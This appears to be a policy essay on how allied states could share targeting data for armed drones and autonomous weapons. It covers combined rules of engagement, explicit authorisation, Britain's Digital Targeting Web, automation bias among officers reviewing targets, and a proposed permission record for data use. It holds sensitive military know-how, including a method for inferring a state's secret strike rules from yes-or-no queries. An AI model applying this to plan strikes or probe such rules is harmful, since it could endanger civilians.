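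Suppose three states share a network of sensors and armed drones. State D requires an officer to approve each engagement. State E lets the drones attack without further approval inside an approved area, and forbids attacks outside it. State F bars attacks on supply lorries because some carry food to civilians. Under the combined rule, a drone may attack only inside E's area and with an officer's approval, and it may never attack a supply lorry.

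| Proposed strike | D | E | F | Shared system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher inside the area, approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attacks |
| Launcher inside the area, not yet approved | No | Yes | Yes | Waits and asks an officer |
| Launcher outside the area, approved | Yes | No | Yes | Doesn't attack |
| Lorry inside the area, approved | Yes | Yes | No | Doesn't attack |
| Lorry outside the area, not approved | No | No | No | Doesn't attack |

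The log needs to list every rule that blocked a strike. If it listed only D's rule for the last row, an officer might supply the missing approval and expect the attack to go ahead.

The outcome also depends on how each declaration is worded. If E had meant that drones outside the area may attack with an officer's approval, the third strike would go ahead. E's area would then have no effect on the combined rule, because D already requires approval everywhere.

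E loses most, because it joined a fast network and now has to wait for an officer every time. Each new member can only shrink the set of permitted strikes. If ten states each allowed 90 per cent of proposed strikes, and their refusals were unrelated, the combined rule would allow about 35 per cent. Real rules overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but a permissive state would still be tempted to take its best weapons off the network.

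Allies could instead apply only the rules of the states that contribute to a strike. If E's drone found a lorry with its own sensor, only E's rule would count. Coalitions already work somewhat like this when one member takes a target that another has refused. But Oktenli worries that a cautious ally could discover afterwards that it was party to a strike its own rules would have forbidden, and in a joint operation the enemy may blame every member. It can also be hard to tell which states contributed once the software has merged several states' sightings into one track. Applying only the contributors' rules seems reasonable for national operations that happen to share a network, and applying the strictest rule seems reasonable for weapons that the allies own or command together.

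Neither version establishes who is responsible for a mistake. Oktenli lists three candidates: the state whose platform fired, the state whose sensors found the target, and the commander who set the threshold. A log would help an inquiry establish what each did, but the allies would still have to agree beforehand on who would be responsible.

### When the strictest rule isn't enough

Some rules of engagement can't be ranked by strictness. Two limits on expected civilian deaths can be, since a limit of two is stricter than a limit of five. But suppose D allows at most two expected civilian deaths, and E allows at most a 10 per cent chance that the target is misidentified. A strike with one expected death and a 15 per cent chance of misidentification passes D's rule and fails E's. A strike with three expected deaths and a 5 per cent chance of misidentification fails D's rule and passes E's.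 Neither rule is stricter, so the system has to apply both.

Applying every rule can also leave the system with no permitted action. If D requires a drone to watch the target for ten minutes before an attack, and F bars drones from flying over the town, the allies can't attack anything there that only a drone can watch. That is usually acceptable for a planned attack, but bad if the target is about to fire on somebody.

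**A state may refuse to reveal its rules.** *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that some American military rules, including rules of engagement, are classified. F could keep its rules on its own server and answer yes or no to each proposed strike, but its answers can reveal the rules too. Suppose F forbids strikes within a secret distance of a school, somewhere between 1 and 1,024 metres. Anyone who can ask about imaginary targets can find that distance to the nearest metre with ten questions, by halving the range each time.

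F could accept questions only about real targets, limit their number and refuse some strikes that its rules allow. These measures would slow a curious ally or a spy, but the unnecessary refusals would also spare some lawful targets. And if the log records only "F refused", allies can't tell when F's software has misclassified a launcher as a lorry.

**A rule that changes while the link is down.** Suppose a drone loses contact at 11.50 and F bans attacks on a further class of target at noon. The drone still has the old rules. Under the architecture of Blycha and colleagues, its authority to attack would lapse at limits set before launch. If it had a ten-minute permission, last renewed at 11.50, that permission would expire at noon, just as the ban took effect, so the drone couldn't break the new rule. With a 30-minute permission, it could attack the banned targets until 12.20.

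Permissions that expire sooner also make the drone easier to stop by jamming, so the allies would have to decide how long permissions last based on how often their rules change. The log should record which version of the rules the drone held, so that investigators can tell whether it followed outdated rules or broke current ones.

**Self-defence.** The strictest rule could stop a ship from shooting down an incoming missile because an officer in D hasn't approved the shot. States won't accept that, so a shared system needs an exception under which the unit in danger follows its own state's rules.

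The exception is hard to keep narrow. In Oktenli's example, one ally treats an action as routine self-defence while another requires specific approval for it. Destroying an incoming missile is clearly self-defence, but allies may disagree about destroying the launcher 80 kilometres away. A workable exception might cover only objects that are approaching the unit and leave too little time to ask for approval. That would still not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew thought the jet was a missile coming straight at them.

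### What code can and can't do for an officer

Nallur points out that designers of rule-based systems must decide in advance which rules to include, and that such systems handle contradictions and unexpected situations badly. The software could send unfamiliar cases to a person, but that works only if there aren't many of them. If a force nominated 3,000 targets a day and the software escalated 5 per cent, officers would receive 150 cases a day, or about one every ten minutes. A team of officers might manage that, but if the software escalated half the targets, the force would gain little speed.

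The main argument for code is that it applies a rule consistently, however tired or frightened the crew is. But if a shared rule contains a mistake, every weapon that loads it will repeat that mistake, whereas an officer who misreads a rule may cause one wrongful strike before a colleague notices.

Engineers can find many such mistakes by testing. A rule with 20 yes-or-no conditions has just over a million combinations, and a computer can try them all. This could prove, for example, that the software never permits an attack on anything marked as a hospital, but not that somebody had marked the clinic. Nobody can test a language model on every possible input, so a model is better suited to raising objections than to giving permission. A model that flags four out of five legal problems that an officer has missed makes the officer's decisions safer, but if it replaces the officer, the fifth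 problem gets through.

Loss of judgement is the most serious objection, because an officer may have good reasons not to fire even when every rule allows it, as the American pilot Houston Cantwell did in Afghanistan. Code leaves more room for that decision if it can only withhold permission than if it contains obligations to attack, as Arkin's governor did. It would be safer to have the code block any strike that breaches the limits on place, time, target class or approval, and to treat a target that passes all of them as one that an officer may consider attacking.

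An audit trail can help establish what happened if it contains enough detail. An entry reading "hostile intent: confirmed" shows only that the software followed the rule. To learn whether the driver at the checkpoint was really attacking, investigators would need the radar track and video behind that entry, the score required to trigger it, and the name of the person who chose that score.

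## What counts as explicit authorisation, and who must give it?

A log entry that an officer approved a strike can mean that the officer studied one vehicle for ten minutes, or that the officer switched on a weapon in the morning and let it choose its own targets all afternoon.

No treaty defines explicit authorisation. A workable definition is approval, by a named person with the necessary authority, to use force against a target or class of targets described in the approval. An officer who lets a countdown run out has not given that approval, and neither has an engineer who connects a sensor to a weapon. A provider that marks an image "releasable to B" has agreed only that B may see it.

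### What an officer can approve

The table compares three kinds of engagement authorisation, using invented examples.

| What the officer approves | What the officer knows at that moment | What the system still decides |
|---|---|---|
| One target: the vehicle under the trees, now | The latest picture of the vehicle, its surroundings and the expected harm | How to reach the vehicle, and whether it is still the same one |
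| A class of targets: missile launchers in a ten-kilometre square until 6 p.m. | What is usually in the square, and how well the weapon recognises launchers | Which objects count as launchers, when to attack them and whether anyone is too close |
| Standing self-defence: incoming missiles while the ship is in the strait | Which threats to expect, and how the crew has set the system | Whether an object is a threat, and when to fire at it |

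Class approvals vary widely in the area and time they cover. An approval for a ten-kilometre square lasting six hours covers 100 times the area and 36 times the duration of one for a one-kilometre square lasting ten minutes. If vehicles that look like launchers turn up at the same rate everywhere, the larger approval gives the weapon 3,600 times as many chances to attack the wrong vehicle. The smaller approval is close to approving a single target, whereas under the larger one the officer's knowledge of the area may be six hours old when the weapon strikes.

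Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a July 2026 attack in Ukraine by a group of Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia that were beyond their operators' control. Their software was trained to attack fuel canisters, which someone had identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them all. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe this as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

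Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. The approval is at fault because that class includes civilians' fuel. The navigation error is a separate fault, and it could have killed the same people even if an officer had approved only that one canister.

Standing self-defence is the oldest kind of automatic engagement. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that automatic air defences have been in use for over 20 years because they react faster than people, and cites an estimate that 89 countries have them. Standing permission to fire in self-defence is narrower than most class approvals in one respect, because it covers only objects coming at the defended unit. But the officer who gives it knows nothing about any particular object, which is how a Patriot battery could mistake a returning Tornado for a missile.

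### What current rules require

The Pentagon set out American policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, so in practice a person can approve a class of targets instead. Weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator before continuing.

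The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. It exempts some supervised systems that defend occupied bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if those systems target objects and not people. The directive therefore mainly controls which weapons American forces may have. The rules of engagement determine who may approve a particular attack.

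In July 2026, while the Pentagon's update of the directive was still pending, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating its definitions. Participants in the debate do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions could matter a great deal to A if it had agreed to share data only with semi-autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 text, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if it attacks "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. "The launchers in that wood" might be such a group, or it might be a class of targets that the weapon has to find for itself, so B could interpret A's condition either way.

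British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The criticism is fair for individual cases, since the phrase wouldn't tell an officer how much involvement a strike near a clinic needs. But *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, clarifies it a little by explaining that the involvement could be real-time supervision or control through operating limits that people set beforehand. Class approval therefore seems to satisfy British policy as well.

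POST writes in a newer briefing that the UK does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons that act without human interference. In an older note, it lists the Phalanx gun, which Britain operates, among automatic air defences. Both statements can be true only if a defensive gun with a crew standing by doesn't count as such a weapon.

NATO allies adopted six principles of responsible use in their 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Traceability could help B's officer trace a nomination back to A's image. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the principles specifies who must approve an engagement, and they aren't legally binding.

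States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. A draft under negotiation in 2025 would have required users to limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation. Fruet (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that the talks in Geneva continued into autumn 2026. The treaty's review conference followed in November.

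Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its content and legal status are still undecided, and because consensus is required, a single state could later prevent it from becoming a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

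None of these rules and principles requires a provider's consent before another state uses its data for autonomous engagement. They deal with the state that builds or uses the weapon. An American weapon could attack using A's data without A's agreement and still comply with Directive 3000.09. A stronger UN text like the 2025 draft probably wouldn't have changed this, because that draft also dealt with users. A's right to be asked has to come from its agreement with B, for example through an "action on" rule.

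### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building a network in which this gap will matter. The Ministry of Defence announced the Digital Targeting Web in May 2025. A month later, the Strategic Defence Review described it as connecting "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" (weapons and other ways of acting on a target), and promised it more than £1 billion. The government committed to delivering a first basic version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027.

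POST describes the Digital Targeting Web as a set of connected services rather than a single system. It will draw on projects such as the Army's Asgard, which soldiers tested in Estonia in 2025. The shared digital infrastructure it relies on is behind schedule. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026) finds that the foundations are strong but that gaps remain in putting the plan into practice. It recommends planning explicitly for integration with allies' systems.

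The UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), written for companies that might supply the technology, sets out the ministry's own aims. It envisages British commanders striking targets quickly with data from satellites, drones and soldiers, "both sovereign and allied". It also requires British targeting data to pass "direct to allied effector based on prioritisation", which would put Britain in A's position. In one scenario, a British carrier group leads the targeting while allies' systems share data "autonomously and dynamically", according to operational need and handling rules.

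The Challenge Book addresses some of A's concerns. It asks suppliers how to maintain handling caveats when data becomes intelligence, and how to keep a record of where data came from when sources are combined. It also calls for access rules that depend on time and context and cover software as well as people. But it includes no step in which a provider agrees to a strike, and it asks how to automate data governance so that it will "enable rather than restrict access", whereas a provider's refusal would restrict access.

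The same document is ambiguous about whether humans or machines make the decisions. It requires that humans "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which literally means that the machine decides. The intended meaning is probably that AI should do the augmenting, because in the scenario on the same page human operators validate the AI's outputs against the rules of engagement. But a supplier who took the sentence literally could build the wrong system.

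Tollast and colleagues quote a blunter strategic principle from the slides for an industry day in March 2026, "automation by default, human by exception". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, has reported the wording as "autonomous by default". The difference matters because software that copies coordinates between systems is automated, whereas "autonomous" suggests software that makes choices. The Challenge Book contains neither phrase, and its closest equivalent is "Assume automation; prove trust". The ministry says publicly that it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, and its slogan could be about moving data rather than firing weapons.

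"Human by exception" is harder to reconcile with explicit authorisation if it applies to strikes. The system would proceed unless someone stepped in, so nobody would have approved the individual target. The strike would be explicitly authorised only if an officer had already authorised strikes on that class of target.

Another principle on the slides is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues respond that safeguards, even automated ones, inherently slow a process down. That is true compared with having no safeguard, but an automated check can be much faster than the telephone call it replaces, and a legal limit that officers settle in advance can prevent an argument later. The principle becomes dangerous when someone drops a check because it can't be made faster. Some practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that they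 doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards, since Britain's enemies don't feel bound by them.

The UK will also train its systems on allied data. Cole and Wilkinson report that in August 2026 it became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. A rule that covered only live intelligence would not apply to this training.

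### 28.8 seconds per target

The European general's goal of 3,000 targets a day covered only their identification. One person reviewing all of them around the clock, without a break, would have 28.8 seconds for each.

Even that is too generous, because nobody works well without a pause. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel each manage 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance and understanding of the situation were significantly worse. The results suggested that people perform badly when they are busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. A reviewer kept to that limit would have about 20 seconds per target.

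More reviewers can solve this part of the problem. Reviewing 3,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take 500 hours. An officer who is busy for 70 per cent of an eight-hour shift provides 5.6 hours, so a force would need about 90 officers a day, plus cover for leave and illness. That is a lot of people, but not impossible for an alliance. However, they would have to be available when the targets arrive. The 2026 campaign against Iran included nearly 900 strikes in its first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds.

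Preparing targets before a war doesn't remove the time pressure on the people who approve them. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation into the strike on the Iranian school. Officials told Bloomberg that work which had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts took days, and that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. If they had three days, a single reviewer working around the clock would have had about four minutes for each. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

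### Whether the reviewer would notice a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flight task that required them to watch gauges and respond to events. Half had a computer aid that signalled when to act. The aid was usually right, but a few times it missed an event or gave a wrong instruction.

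When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid on the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges in front of them were correct.

These were students in a laboratory, and other work finds a smaller effect. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of software that advises doctors and other health workers. Pooled results from several of those studies showed that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with having no software.

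In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to targeting: identifying aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Training might therefore help, but a short introductory course could leave officers with just enough knowledge to trust AI too much. Soldiers may behave differently, because the participants were members of the public and no one's life depended on their answers.

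Accurate software creates a further difficulty, because its mistakes are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. An officer who has approved 99 correct nominations may likewise miss the mistake when the software nominates the crane.

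Suppose 2 per cent of the 3,000 daily nominations, or 60, are wrong. If the officers missed 30 per cent of those, 18 would get through. If they followed the software as often as Skitka's students did, 39 would. Neither rate comes from real targeting, so these figures only illustrate how much the outcome depends on the officers' miss rate, which armed forces could measure. They could add known false nominations to the queue, block them from reaching a weapon, and count how many the officers catch. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way.

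This evidence does not justify removing the officer, who would still stop 21 to 42 of the 60. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement from the experience of an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, but concedes in the title that people make terrible mistakes too. A better comparison is between an officer who has time and independent evidence and one who has 20 seconds and a label.

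### When approving a class of targets is reasonable

Missile defence is the strongest argument for approving a class of targets rather than each target. Suppose twelve missiles are a minute away from a ship and an officer needs 15 seconds to check each one. The officer can check only four before the first missiles hit, so requiring individual approval would leave the ship undefended against the other eight. The officer can contribute more by preparing the firing rules carefully beforehand, as Aegis crews do, and by being ready to stop the guns.

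Missiles are also an unusually clear class of target, and shooting one down kills nobody on board. The danger is that an object taken for a missile is really an aircraft, so the permission should lapse when the threat ends. A ship that leaves the strait, or learns that friendly jets are returning, should go back to individual approval unless another attack begins.

Jamming is a weaker reason for class approval than the defence of a ship. If the enemy cuts the link to an armed drone, the drone can't get approval for a new target, and supporters of class approval point out that a jammer can defeat a force that always needs a link. That is a serious military problem. But a ship that holds its fire may sink, while a drone that holds its fire usually just lets a target escape. The escape may help the enemy, but it doesn't harm civilians near the target.

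An intermediate option is for an officer to approve an attack on one vehicle while the link still works. The drone can then finish the attack without contact if it can still recognise the vehicle and check the area around it. This would overcome much of the jamming without letting the drone choose a new target. It fails if the vehicle disappears for a while, because the drone may then follow a different one.

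Class approval under jamming seems defensible in places with few civilians, for targets that can be identified by their activity, such as an air defence radar that is transmitting. The approval should also cap the number of attacks, to limit how many mistaken strikes an error in the class could cause. An officer should individually approve any strike on B's launcher, because it looks like a crane and is parked 150 metres from a clinic. If the link is down, the drone should not attack the launcher.

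The exception would be a launcher about to fire at a city, where the case for acting without contact is almost as strong as in missile defence. But the drone would need good evidence that a launch was imminent, and it would not have that if it had mistaken a crane for a launcher with its tube raised.

### How the provider could give its permission

All of this concerns the engagement authorisation. A and B would have to design A's use authorisation themselves, though most of the components exist. DSEI, a London defence exhibition, reports that Rear Admiral Stroude put data-centric security and gateways between classification levels at the top of the Digital Targeting Web's priorities. Data-centric security attaches protection to the data itself as well as to the network. A gateway that can already check whether B may see an image could also check whether B may use it for a strike.

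The permission should be a separate record that B's software attaches to the nomination. One for the launcher might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Given by | A's duty targeting officer, by name |
| Intelligence covered | The 09.40 image and anything B's software derived from it |
| Target | The vehicle under the trees |
| Permitted use | One artillery strike that an officer in B approves |
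| Not permitted | Engagement by an autonomous weapon, or training a model |
| Condition | B looks at the vehicle again within five minutes of firing |
| Valid | 10.05 to 10.20 |
| Withdrawal | By message to B's fire-control desk, which must acknowledge it |

B's system would release the target to the battery only if this permission and B's own engagement authorisation were both valid at that moment. They could arrive in either order, but neither should substitute for the other. If A doesn't answer, B should treat that as a refusal.

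Authorisation must come from someone in A with the power to commit the government to this use, which the analyst who wrote the report normally lacks. A could post an officer to B's headquarters with authority to approve routine requests, which might cut a ten-minute wait to one minute. The officer would need access to A's analysts and a lawyer. Without that access, the officer would be in the same position as the Dutch red card holders at Hawija, who could refuse a strike but had little information on which to base the decision.

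**How much it covers.** A would face the same overload as B. If its data contributed to 30 per cent of 3,000 nominations a day, it would receive 900 requests, one every 96 seconds. If A gave advance permission for launchers in open country, and this cut the requests to a tenth, its officer would have 16 minutes for each. For defence against incoming missiles, A should give a standing permission before the first attack, because nobody will have time to ask.

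**How permission ends.** A has two ways to stop a strike after agreeing to it. It can send a withdrawal, which takes seconds if the link works, or let the permission expire. Suppose B's system has to renew A's permission every two minutes. If A withdraws it just after a renewal and the message gets lost, B can still fire for almost two minutes, and a shell fired at the last moment might fly for another 30 seconds. The shell could therefore land almost two and a half minutes after A withdrew permission.

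In its acknowledgement, B should list what it has stopped (the nomination, the order to the battery and any copy it passed to another ally) and what it can't stop, such as a shell already in the air. A should give a reason for the withdrawal when it can, because B's response depends on it. If the vehicle turns out to be a crane, B shouldn't attack it using anyone's data, but a change of policy by A's minister affects only B's use of A's data.

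The state supplying the intelligence and the state carrying out the strikes should both keep a signed copy of the authorisation, and the striking state should record which permission each strike used. The supplier would then know more about the strikes, and that knowledge could later count as evidence of complicity or of participation in the war. A government worried about this may prefer to give permission for a whole class of strikes so that it knows less about each one, though a court might treat deliberate ignorance as wilful blindness. For strikes near civilians, individual requests seem worth the legal risk, because they are the supplier's only chance to mention a hazard such as a nearby clinic.

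The field that excludes autonomous weapons guards against B switching to automatic engagement without A noticing. If the permission covers only strikes that an officer approves, B's system has to check its own mode before using A's data, and changing the mode makes the permission invalid. B could still falsify the setting, or have an officer press "approve" every 20 seconds. A could detect such rapid approvals fairly easily by asking B to report the average time its officers spend on each one, which would reveal little about B's operations.
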